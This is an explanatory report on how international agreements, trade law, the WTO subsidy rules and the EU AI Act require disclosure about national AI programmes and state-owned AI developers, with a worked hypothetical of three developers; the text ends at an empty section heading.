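# International Commitments on Transparency of National AI Programmes and State-Owned Developers

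## National AI programmes and the kinds of disclosure commitment

A transparency commitment is a promise by a state to give specified information to other states, an international body or the public. In artificial intelligence (AI), such a promise may cover a national AI programme, meaning civilian or military AI development that a government runs, funds or directs. It may also cover a state-owned developer, meaning a laboratory or company that builds AI systems and is owned or controlled by a state. Governments have reported to each other on chemical plants, nuclear material and subsidised industries for decades, but reporting on AI is much more recent.

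Many governments are pursuing what they call AI sovereignty, meaning control over domestic AI systems, training data and cloud computing. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* reports that Brazil announced a $4 billion plan in July 2024, with about $1 billion of it for state-owned technology firms, and that South Korea promised computing power and staff to five consortia that are developing a Korean model. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) reports that delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that defined AI sovereignty as complete independence from foreign technology platforms. No country is close to that kind of independence. Many of these national programmes still buy chips or cloud services from American or Chinese companies, so foreign suppliers already know part of what a government is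 building.

### Forms of state involvement

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* sorts government involvement into binding rules, non-binding guidance, investment, procurement and use, and informal influence. Disclosure commitments about national programmes mostly concern investment, procurement, and work by a state's own staff. These arrangements vary a good deal, and outsiders learn much more about some than about others.

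France runs a military programme through AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. In October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced an order with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange for Europe's most powerful classified AI supercomputer, to train and specialise models. The machine, named Asgard, opened in September 2025 (*France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer*, 2025). AMIAD also steers a three-year agreement with the French company Mistral AI, according to Army Recognition's report on a January 2026 ministry press release. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, October 2026) lists a command-and-control system called Arcadia and a robotic unit called Pendragon among the armed forces' projects. The public therefore knows the names and the suppliers, but the work on Asgard is secret.

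A ministry can also lead a largely civilian project. President Trump created the US Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Secretary of Energy in charge. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directs the Energy Department to build a platform that connects federal scientific data to the national laboratories' supercomputers. Researchers are to use it to train scientific foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to particular tasks. By October 2026 the portfolio held 297 projects led by universities, national laboratories and companies, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than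 $5 billion and industry a further $2.5 billion, partly in computing and access to models.

In Thailand, a public research institute called the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA) developed Pathumma, an open-source model that handles Thai text, images and speech, at its electronics and computer centre, NECTEC. It has since launched ThaiLLM, a national language model, with ministries and private partners. NSTDA discloses the model's two sizes (8 billion and 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of Thai training data (over 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words), and lets anyone download it. The Nation Thailand's *ThaiLLM launched to strengthen Thailand's national AI capacity* (2026) lists the full names of four models built on ThaiLLM, including the current Pathumma. Pathumma's full name includes "qwen3", the name of a model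 family from the Chinese company Alibaba, which suggests that ThaiLLM is itself built on a foreign model. Few governments put this kind of detail in a press release, and here readers have to infer it from a file name.

Saudi Arabia owns its main AI company, Humain, outright. Humain builds data centres and the Arabic language model ALLaM. Since November 2026, the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, has held 51% of the company and the state oil company Aramco 49%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. A sovereign wealth fund may instead take a small stake in a private laboratory. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, named the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its $13 billion funding round of September 2025. Such a minority shareholder may learn about the company, but it cannot normally order the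 company to report to anyone.

Finally, a government can hire private laboratories. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to prototype military AI tools. Official announcements gave little detail. Most of what outsiders know comes from *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), based on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The department has stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over surveillance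 and autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

These arrangements can overlap, as when AMIAD depends on Mistral or Thai banks' technology companies build on the state's model. A commitment that named only state-owned developers would not cover OpenAI's classified work, and one about ministries' own projects might not cover Humain. Which category a company like Humain falls into depends on legal tests of ownership and control, which differ between agreements.

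### Why states want the information and why owners withhold it

Safety is the reason for disclosure that governments can most easily state in public. The effects of errors and misuse can cross borders, and some state projects work in high-stakes fields. LawAI, commenting on the Genesis Mission, notes that dual-use problems, where the same finding can serve medicine or a weapon, come up routinely in biotechnology, and that AI, large datasets and automated laboratories speed up such research. A neighbouring government would want to know what safeguards the project has and to hear quickly if they failed.

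Military planners also worry about surprise. In its contracts, the Pentagon asks AI companies to help forecast the risks of coming models "to avoid strategic surprise", as quoted in Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. The US government pays for this warning even though the leading American laboratories are in its own country. It cannot buy such a forecast from a rival's military laboratory, so it has to rely on intelligence work or an agreement under which the rival discloses some information.

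Competitors also have an interest in financial disclosure. In EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), the consultant Jesse Marks says Saudi Arabia may be lining up state institutions behind one industry, with the Public Investment Fund supplying capital, Aramco supplying energy and industrial demand, and Humain supplying computing. Marks also suggests a less favourable interpretation, that the deal moves financial risk between state bodies without proving that the business works. A foreign company that competes with Humain cannot tell from outside whether a low price reflects efficiency or state support. A trade official would ask for the value of the whole transaction, which includes computing and digital assets, but the owners published only the value of the cash part, $2.6 billion.

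However, owners have their own reasons for secrecy, some of them good. France has named defence AI an essential security interest, and a ministry text republished by AASSDN, an association of former members of the French secret services, calls for complete protection of the technology from design to deployment. Inspectors need the addresses of large computing sites, but attackers could use even this basic information to choose targets. CNAS notes that Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates knocked out two of Amazon's three regional data centres there.

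Commercial secrecy also matters. The Genesis order calls for policies on trade secrets and requires outside partners to comply with classification and export-control rules. States also have a bargaining motive for withholding information, because a state that discloses first gives away something it could have traded. Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategy at OpenAI and used to work at the Pentagon, told a conference in November 2026 that the United States should watch what information it can expect in return for what it shares in any AI talks with China (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

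Some secrecy has no such justification. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an October 2026 memo in which the US Deputy Secretary of War complains that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classification. It also quotes an Air Force notice that cites high error rates and frequent overclassification. A classification marking is therefore weak evidence that disclosure would do harm, but other governments see only the marking and cannot judge whether the secrecy is justified.

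### Four questions about any commitment

Four questions describe any transparency commitment: who must disclose, what they must disclose, to whom, and whether anyone can check.

An agreement between states normally binds the state, even where a company holds the information to be disclosed. The government then needs domestic power to obtain that information, through ownership, contract or legislation. Commitments can require a state to disclose only that a programme exists, or also its budget, computing capacity, model capabilities and accidents. Proposals for AI agreements often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens, so training a model with 30 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

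What a state will disclose depends on the audience. A government may tell an international secretariat in confidence what it would never publish, and it may tell one ally what it would not tell the secretariat. The hardest part is verification, in which other states or an international body test whether a declaration is correct and complete. Completeness is harder to test than correctness. For example, a visit to Asgard could confirm what France had stated about it, but could not show that France had no second machine.

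Few disclosures about state AI go to other governments. One that does is *LANTA Supercomputer* (2026), Thailand's entry for its national supercomputer in an online policy database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The table lists it alongside three disclosures from the programmes above.

| Disclosure | Who discloses | What | To whom | Who can check |
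|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LANTA Supercomputer* entry | Thailand's national contact point | Operator, speed (8.15 petaflops), uses, including work on ThaiLLM | The OECD and the public | OECD staff edit entries; they have no right to inspect the machine |
| Annual report under the White House order | The Secretary of Energy | Platform status, research results, partnerships | The President | The President's own advisers |
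| Pentagon contracts that Biddle describes | The Department of Defense, after a lawsuit | Contract terms, with heavy redactions | The Intercept and its readers | Courts, on whether the department released what the law requires |
| Humain's ownership, in Arab News | Its two shareholders | Shares and cash paid | The public | The statement gives outsiders no access to check |

Even a released document may not establish what the parties agreed, as the Pentagon contracts showed. One contract document asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom refuse a military request. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the records request covered only final, executed contracts and that none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed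 version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI maintains that it rejected the wording and that the executed agreement does not contain it. A foreign government reading another state's paperwork should expect more difficulty, since a domestic court case left open whether this document was the signed version.

### Reports, declarations, notifications and inspections

States have developed several instruments for disclosure, and a treaty may combine them. For example, France and other countries could agree to be open about military AI computing.

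Under a periodic reporting commitment, France would report regularly, perhaps once a year, on how it was carrying out the agreement, including which rules it had adopted, which office was responsible and what it had spent. The state writes the report itself and chooses what to emphasise. Such reports are easy to produce and show which governments take an agreement seriously, but it is hard to call a report with little detail a violation.

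A declaration is stricter. France would list all its facilities, stocks or activities of a defined kind, such as every military computing site above a certain size, with its location and capacity. France would present the list as complete, so leaving out a site would be a breach. This gives a declaration some value even when nobody may visit the sites, because other governments can compare it with satellite pictures, export records and accounts from former workers. If they find a false entry, it is much harder to explain away than a vague paragraph.

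Both of these can be months out of date. A notification is a message that a state sends when a defined event happens or is about to happen, such as the start of a very large training run or a serious accident. Its usefulness depends on how clearly the agreement defines the event. A ministry can avoid reporting an embarrassing accident by deciding that it was not "serious". A threshold in FLOP leaves less room for interpretation, although the ministry still calculates the figure itself.

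In an inspection, outsiders visit a site and compare what they find with what the state declared, so they need a declaration to start from. The site will also contain secrets unrelated to the inspection. Negotiators address this through managed access, a set of rules that let the host hide sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. At a computing site, the host might show the number and type of chips but keep the models and data out of view. This may be enough if the inspectors want an upper limit on what the site could train, but a chip count reveals little about what anyone has trained there.

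### Treaties and political commitments

States can put any of these instruments into a treaty or into a political commitment. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law. An agreement with any title, such as "charter" or "protocol", can be a treaty if the states meant to bind themselves legally. A party that breaks a treaty is responsible under international law, and if the breach is serious enough, the other parties may suspend their own performance. Some treaties also send disputes to a court or tribunal.

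A political commitment is a promise between states that is not legally binding, though a government that breaks it may lose trust or face retaliation. Governments sign such commitments because they are not binding. Ministers can often conclude one without a vote in parliament and can revise it quickly, which matters in AI because a technical threshold may be out of date within a year or two. A state that would refuse a treaty on its military AI might accept a political commitment and then get used to reporting, but it might equally stop reporting as soon as it became inconvenient.

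The legal force of a commitment does not determine how much detail it requires. The Vienna Document, a political commitment among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, provides for yearly exchanges of figures on armed forces, notice of large exercises, and inspections. A treaty may require only a general report every few years, or may allow governments to withhold whatever they consider essential to their security.

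A disclosure duty under national law, however detailed, differs from an international commitment. The Genesis order requires a yearly report on the platform's capabilities, which would include much of what a foreign government would want to know. But the order creates no rights that anyone outside the US government could enforce, a later president could revoke it, and the United States has not promised any other state the report.

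## When disclosure rules reach a state-owned developer

The same laboratory can be part of the state under one agreement and an ordinary business under another, because their legal tests differ. The law of state responsibility determines whose acts count as the state's. The Council of Europe's AI convention covers public authorities and the private actors that work for them. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, uses a test based on shares, votes and board seats, while the test in the World Trade Organization (WTO) subsidies agreement is based on who receives public money. The European Union's AI Act is EU legislation and applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, including foreign governments.

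A hypothetical country outside the EU has joined all the agreements and has three AI developers. The first is a research institute that parliament created by statute and a ministry funds. It gives its language model away. The second is a company that sells access to its own model. A sovereign wealth fund holds 60% of it, and private investors hold the rest. The third is a company that also sells access to a model. The government directly holds 40% of it and may appoint five of its nine directors. In both companies, every share carries one vote. The table gives the likely result for each developer under each set of rules.

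| Rules | Public research institute | Company 60% owned by a sovereign fund | Company 40% owned, with five of nine directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | All its acts if it is a state organ; otherwise only its use of governmental powers and acts the state directs | Only its use of governmental powers and acts the state directs | Same as the 60% company |
| AI convention, Article 3(1)(a) | Covered as a public authority | Covered only for work on the state's behalf | Same as the 60% company |
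| CPTPP list and information on request | Not covered, because it is not commercial | Covered through the fund's votes, if revenue is high enough | Covered through the board majority, if revenue is high enough |
| WTO subsidy notification | Depends on the subsidy, not on who owns the recipient | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act | Probably a provider, if it releases a large enough model in the EU | A provider, if it sells one there | A provider, if it sells one there |

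### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) contains the standard rules for attributing conduct to a state. The Commission's members are lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to codify international law. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them. The articles do not require anyone to disclose anything. But if a treaty does, and somebody breaks that duty by, for example, giving inspectors a false figure, the other parties can use the articles to determine whether the false statement counts as the state's.

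Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, even when that conduct is commercial. Its organs are its ministries, armed forces, courts and any other body that domestic law treats as part of the state. A defence ministry's AI agency, such as France's AMIAD, is clearly an organ.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the state's formal structure that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The state is responsible for their conduct only when they are using that authority. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company polices its trains, but not for how it sells tickets. In one case, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal treated a foundation established by the Iranian state as a public body. The foundation held property for charitable purposes under close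 government control, and it could identify property for seizure. According to the Commission, neither the size of the state's shareholding nor the label "public" or "private" in domestic law decides whether the state is responsible for a body's conduct.

Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct in question. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice interpreted control to mean effective control of the particular operations. A shareholder's general influence falls well short of this. The Commission's commentary compares cases about companies that Iran owned. A company's seizure of property was not Iran's act if nothing showed that Iran had used its shares to make the company seize it, but it was if Iran had used its control to bring about a particular result.

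If its founding statute makes the institute part of the ministry, everything it does is the state's conduct. If the statute makes it a separate legal person, whether its conduct counts as the state's under Article 5 depends on its powers. Suppose the law also lets it certify AI systems before ministries may use them. Its certification decisions would be acts of the state, but training a language model probably would not.

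Neither company has powers of this kind, so the state is responsible for their conduct only under Article 8. If a minister tells the fund-owned company to start a very large training run and hide it from a treaty body, both the run and the concealment are the state's acts. If the managers decide this on their own, neither is the state's act, even though a state fund owns 60% of the company. Similarly, the votes of the other company's government-appointed directors count as the state's conduct if they follow a minister's order, but not if the directors use their own judgment. Other governments seldom see board papers, so they would find such an order hard to prove.

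A treaty can avoid most of this difficulty by requiring each government to declare every training run above a given size on its territory. If the responsible ministry leaves one out, that omission breaches the treaty, and nobody has to prove that the state controlled the developer. Attribution matters much more under a treaty that covers only "activities of a party" and does not define them. Negotiators can write their own definition, which takes precedence over the Commission's articles.

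### Public authorities under the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(1)(a) covers AI activities by public authorities and by private actors acting on their behalf. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) defines a public authority as any entity of public law, from a municipality to a supranational body, and any private person exercising official authority. The report is meant to help readers understand the convention but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

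According to the report, a private actor acts on an authority's behalf when the authority delegates responsibilities to it or directs it to act, for example under a government contract. This test does not depend on ownership, so it covers contractors that the trade agreements leave out. A private laboratory that runs a benefits chatbot for a ministry falls under Article 3(1)(a) for that work, even if the state owns none of its shares.

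The institute is a public authority because a statute created it under public law. The convention would cover its released model, subject to exclusions for defence, national security and unreleased research. The two companies are private-law entities, so the convention treats their government contracts as public work and their consumer products as private activity. Some countries, however, set up state companies by special statute under public law, and such a company would apparently be a public authority whatever it sold. Two developers with the same owner and product could therefore differ in status because of the legal form a legislature chose.

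Article 3(1)(b) requires much less for private activity. Each party must address the risks and declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, attribute this to conflicting pressures in the negotiations. They cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to limit the convention to public authorities and those acting for them. They also object that neither the convention nor the explanatory report defines the other measures. They found that only Norway, among the first ten signatories, had declared that it would apply the principles to private actors.

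A government that would prefer not to discuss its AI company could use this flexibility to classify the company's sales as private activity and describe a voluntary code as its chosen measure. The convention's periodic reports cover both halves of Article 3(1), so the government would still have to report on the private sector, but it could do so without naming the company.

### Shares, votes and board seats in the CPTPP

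Ownership matters much more in trade law, because negotiators worry that state-backed companies will undercut private ones. The most detailed rules are in Chapter 17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, available in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*. The United States signed the agreement in 2016 and abandoned it in 2017. The remaining countries carried most of it over into the CPTPP but suspended some provisions. *Taming Leviathan as Merchant*, an article on how Chapter 17 will operate, concludes that the suspensions do not substantially affect the chapter.

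A state-owned enterprise under Chapter 17 must be principally engaged in commercial activities. The state must also meet one of the following conditions:

- it directly owns more than 50% of the share capital;
- it controls more than 50% of the voting rights through ownership interests;
- it has the power to appoint a majority of the board or an equivalent body.

Commercial activities are profit-oriented activities in which the enterprise sells goods or services in quantities and at prices it sets. The institute does not meet this part of the definition because it gives its model away, and a footnote excludes non-profit and cost-recovery work. The CPTPP's disclosure rules therefore do not cover the institute, even though it is the developer closest to the state under the AI convention. If the institute created a subsidiary to sell access to the model, the subsidiary would need its own assessment.

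The fund holds the shares in the fund-owned company, so the state probably does not "directly" own them, and the company falls outside the share-capital test. But the voting test does not contain the word "directly". The state owns the fund and the fund casts 60% of the votes, so the state controls a majority through ownership interests. A government that argues the fund's managers vote as they see fit would have to show that the state cannot instruct them.

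It might also point out that Chapter 17 exempts sovereign wealth funds from most of its rules, but that exemption names only the funds. The next paragraph of the chapter, on independent pension funds, exempts both the funds and the enterprises they own or control, which suggests that the negotiators would have named the sovereign funds' enterprises if they had meant to exempt them. Singapore also negotiated a special annex for enterprises under its sovereign funds, which it would hardly have needed if the chapter did not cover them. Under the annex, Singapore satisfies the listing duty for such an enterprise if it publishes the fund's annual report, or if the enterprise has securities on a recognised exchange or files annual accounts to international standards. A Singaporean version of the fund-owned company might therefore never appear on a list.

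The government's 40% of shares and votes in the remaining company is too low to meet either the share or the voting test, but the company still falls within the definition because the government can appoint five of its nine directors, even if it has never used that power. If the government could appoint only four, the company would fall outside the definition, however closely its directors followed ministers' wishes.

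Other definitions would still include such a company. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counts any commercial entity in which a government has a controlling interest, and accepts that a significant minority stake can provide one, according to *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* (Bekker, 2023). The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA, also covers companies that a state has the power to control through a minority or indirect stake. A government can currently keep an AI company out of the CPTPP rules by selling some shares and giving up one board seat, while remaining by far the largest shareholder.

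Canada has proposed amending the CPTPP definition, according to *2025 Committee Reports* (2025) from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. Senior officials recommended only a study of whether modern treaty practice and OECD guidelines call for new wording, according to the UK government's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) General Review Report* (2025). The same review recommends negotiating AI provisions, but under electronic commerce. VietnamPlus' *CPTPP charts new course for development following 11th Commission Meeting* (2026) reports that members have since endorsed a negotiating plan, which they expect to be substantially complete by mid-2027. The areas it lists do not include state-owned enterprises.

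### What CPTPP members must disclose

Every member must give the others a list of its state-owned enterprises, or publish one on an official website, within six months of joining, and must update the list each year. Chapter 17 does not require any description of the enterprises, so other governments would learn little about an AI company from the list except that the country considers it state-owned.

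The more useful information comes on request. Another member first has to explain in writing how the company's activities may be affecting trade or investment between the two countries. The owner must then promptly supply:

- the combined shares and votes that the state and its enterprises hold, and any special voting rights;
- the government titles of officials who serve on the board or as officers;
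- annual revenue and total assets for the latest three years available;
- any exemptions and immunities that the company enjoys under domestic law;
- other public information that the request asks for, such as accounts and audits.

Members can also ask about non-commercial assistance, the chapter's term for help that a state-owned enterprise receives because the state owns or controls it. This includes grants, cheap loans, share purchases that a private investor would not normally make, and goods and services on better than commercial terms, apart from general infrastructure. If the ministry sold the fund-owned company time on a national supercomputer at a quarter of the market price, the government would have to name, on request, the agency that provides the computing and the enterprises that may receive it. It would also have to give the scheme's legal basis, purpose, prices, annual budget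 and duration, and explain why it left out any relevant point.

An analyst could divide the budget by the price to estimate how much computing the company received, which gives a rough upper limit on the models it could have trained with that help. Chapter 17 does not require the government to report what a model can do, which safety tests it passed or what data it was trained on. The requesting government cannot publish an answer that the owner marks as confidential, so even the financial details may never reach outside researchers.

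The size threshold exempts many developers. The transparency rules do not apply to an enterprise whose commercial revenue fell below a set amount in any one of the previous three financial years. The amount began at 200 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund accounting unit based on a basket of currencies. The CPTPP Committee on State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies' *2022 Committee Report* (2022) raised it to 221,047,735.69 SDR, or roughly $300 million, for 2022 to 2024. According to DFAT, members were still discussing in July 2025 how to calculate the next figure.

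The threshold is based on revenue, and AI developers often spend heavily for years before they earn much. If the fund-owned company earned 150 million SDR three years ago, 400 million the year after and 900 million last year, it would still be exempt because of the first year's revenue. It could have spent several billion on computing in the meantime. Trade negotiators had good reason to spare small state firms the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of whether an AI developer matters to other countries. A threshold based on assets or computing capacity would cover such a company earlier.

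The rules also have gaps for enterprises of regional and local governments. Malaysia, Mexico and Viet Nam have excluded these enterprises from the whole transparency article. Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, New Zealand and Peru have excluded them from the annual list. If a Canadian province bought an AI laboratory, Canada would not have to list it, but another member could still ask Canada about the laboratory's ownership and revenue.

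This will matter in talks with the United Arab Emirates. VietnamPlus reports that CPTPP members agreed in November 2026 to open accession negotiations with the Emirates, Indonesia and the Philippines. Abu Dhabi, one of the federation's seven emirates, runs the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, and its sovereign fund Mubadala has invested in the AI company G42. If the Emirates obtained the exclusion that Mexico has, the transparency article might not apply to the country's best-known AI developers. Even without the exclusion, the Technology Innovation Institute could argue that it is a research body and not a commercial enterprise.

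Members have been slow to circulate the basic list. At the September 2022 meeting, Canada, New Zealand and Viet Nam had circulated theirs, while Australia, Japan, Mexico, Peru and Singapore were still updating their own. A year later, the chair reminded all members to send notifications, according to the CPTPP Committee on State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies' *CPTPP Committee Report 2023 SOEs and Designated Monopolies* (2023). By then, New Zealand had added one entity to its list.

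The chapter puts more pressure on members once a dispute starts. If a member complains that a state-owned enterprise discriminates or receives harmful assistance, each side may send the other written questions, with 30 days for an answer. If a government does not cooperate, the panel should draw adverse inferences, which means assuming that the missing information would hurt that government's case. This procedure does not cover complaints about the transparency article itself. A government that sends its list late risks some embarrassment in committee.

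### Subsidy notifications at the WTO

The WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures covers subsidies regardless of who owns the recipient. Article 1 defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body that confers a benefit, meaning better terms than the market would offer. Article 25 requires members to notify the WTO of subsidies that are specific to certain enterprises or industries. Each notification must give the subsidy's form, amount or annual budget, purpose, and duration, along with statistics that let others judge its effect on trade.

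This can cover private developers as well as state-owned ones, but the agreement concerns trade in goods, which limits what it reveals about AI. A grant to a factory that makes AI chips or servers is clearly covered, but a grant to develop an online chatbot looks more like support for a service. WTO members have never agreed on how to classify software delivered over the internet. The CPTPP's rules on assistance do cover services, so a CPTPP member could ask about the chatbot grant.

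Applying the agreement also requires deciding whether the body that pays is public. In a 2011 case between China and the United States, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a public body is one that possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority, and that majority state ownership alone is not enough to show this. This test is close to the International Law Commission's Article 5, which the Appellate Body discussed.

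For the fund-owned company, the government would first ask whether the fund is a public body and, if it is, whether a private investor would have bought the shares at the same price. If a private investor would have, the company received no benefit and there is nothing to notify. The government answers these questions itself before it decides what to file. For the company with the 40% state holding, the government invested directly, so only the question about price applies. The institute can give a subsidy or receive one. If it gives a chip designer free supercomputer time, the value of that time may be notifiable, but the ministry's funding of the institute's own non-commercial research is unlikely to be.

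Compliance has become much worse since the WTO began. The WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026) reports that by 30 October 2026, 73 members had filed their 2025 subsidy notifications, which were due by 30 June 2025, and 93 had not. The submission rate fell from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025. These rates include "nil" notifications, which members file when they believe they have no meaningful subsidies to report, according to GIGA, a German research institute. The share of members that have disclosed an actual subsidy is therefore lower than 44%.

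Some of the missing reports may never arrive. In April 2026, 100 WTO members had not filed their subsidy reports for 2025, 78 had not filed for 2023 and 80 had not filed for 2021, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). Only seven of the 100 filed over the next six months. The older figures suggest that nearly half the members skip a cycle.

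Lack of staff explains part of this. In October, members that spoke in the committee acknowledged limited capacity and poor coordination between domestic agencies. But the WTO invited 33 developing and least-developed members to a November 2026 session where its staff would help them draft notifications, and only nine had accepted. The committee's chair plans a webinar in early 2027 on using AI tools to prepare the reports. These tools might save officials time, but they will not help much where a government doesn't want its competitors to know what it pays.

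Large AI powers do file notifications, and the committee was reviewing 2025 notifications from China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, among others. Its members can ask written questions about a notification, and under Article 25.10 they can report a subsidy that another member has left out. The United States did this in October 2011, when it listed about 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones that the two governments had not notified. The procedure works only if outsiders can find evidence of a programme, such as a published budget or a company's accounts. There is less such evidence when a ministry quietly gives a laboratory cheap electricity or computing.

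### Providers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act instead requires developers themselves to disclose, as a condition of access to a market of about 450 million people. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person, company, public authority, agency or other body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The definition applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A technology ministry outside the EU could therefore be a provider in the same way as OpenAI.

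General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks. European Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model that generates text or images is general-purpose. A 30-billion-parameter model that the institute trained with about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP would probably fall below that threshold. If the institute instead adapted an existing foreign model, as many national programmes do, the guidelines would treat it as a provider only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

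If the institute trained a larger model, it could still argue that it had not placed the model on the market, since the Act defines this as supply in the course of a commercial activity. That argument might fail, because under the Commission's general guidance on EU product rules a non-profit body can act commercially when it supplies products in a business context, and European companies may build products on the institute's free model. Both companies in the example sell access, so they could not make this argument.

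A provider of any general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. And it must publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. No trade agreement requires anything comparable to the technical documentation, which includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data sources, training compute in FLOP, training time and energy use.

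The institute could avoid part of the work by releasing the model under a free and open-source licence and publishing its parameters and architecture. It would then need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model posed a systemic risk. A provider from outside the EU also needs an authorised representative there, though a similar exemption applies to open-source models.

The Act presumes systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A state-owned company that planned to sell a very large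 model in Europe might therefore have to tell the Commission about it before training finished.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine for an institute with no sales would be €15 million.

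A state developer can avoid these disclosure rules by staying out of the EU market. The Act also excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore produces detailed information about models that governments want to sell or share, but almost none about those they keep for their own use. The information goes mainly to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets, so another government would see only what the provider or the Commission publishes.

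### Could state immunity block enforcement?

State immunity is the rule that one state's courts may not judge another state. Most countries now apply a restrictive version, which protects sovereign acts, such as policing or diplomacy, but not commercial ones. The 2004 UN convention on the subject follows this approach. It is not in force, but courts often use it as evidence of customary law.

The two companies would have a weak claim to immunity. They are separate legal persons, and selling access to a language model is an ordinary commercial activity open to any private firm. In *LG v Rina* (2020), two firms that had certified a ferry on behalf of Panama before it sank argued that they shared Panama's immunity. The EU's Court of Justice held that immunity did not prevent an Italian court from hearing the case unless the firms had used public powers. A developer would similarly have to show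 that it had used such powers, and a government's shares or board seats would not be enough.

The institute has a better argument for immunity, especially if it is legally part of the ministry. It could argue that publishing a free model in the national language is a cultural or scientific policy of the state. But courts usually give more weight to the nature of an act than to its purpose, and private companies also publish free models. There is little legal authority on whether immunity applies to a regulator's fine, because the law developed around court proceedings. Immunity from enforcement is stronger. Even if a fine were valid, the Commission could not normally collect it from an embassy's bank account or other property that a state uses for public purposes.

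Article 17.5 of the CPTPP, as published by Global Affairs Canada, requires each member to let its courts hear civil claims against foreign state-owned enterprises over commercial activity on its territory, if those courts could hear similar claims against other companies. The article does not mention regulators' fines, and the EU is not a CPTPP member.

A government can obstruct a regulator without relying on immunity. The European Commission opened a competition case against the Russian state-controlled gas company Gazprom in September 2012. A week later, President Putin issued a decree that barred strategic companies from giving information to foreign authorities without the Russian government's permission. The Commission continued the case, partly because Gazprom had customers and assets in Europe that it did not want to lose, and Gazprom accepted binding commitments in 2018. A state-owned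 AI company with European customers would face similar pressure to cooperate, but the institute would face much less because it has no European revenue to lose. If the Commission ordered the institute to withdraw its model, European users who had already downloaded a copy could keep running it.

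## Reporting under existing AI agreements

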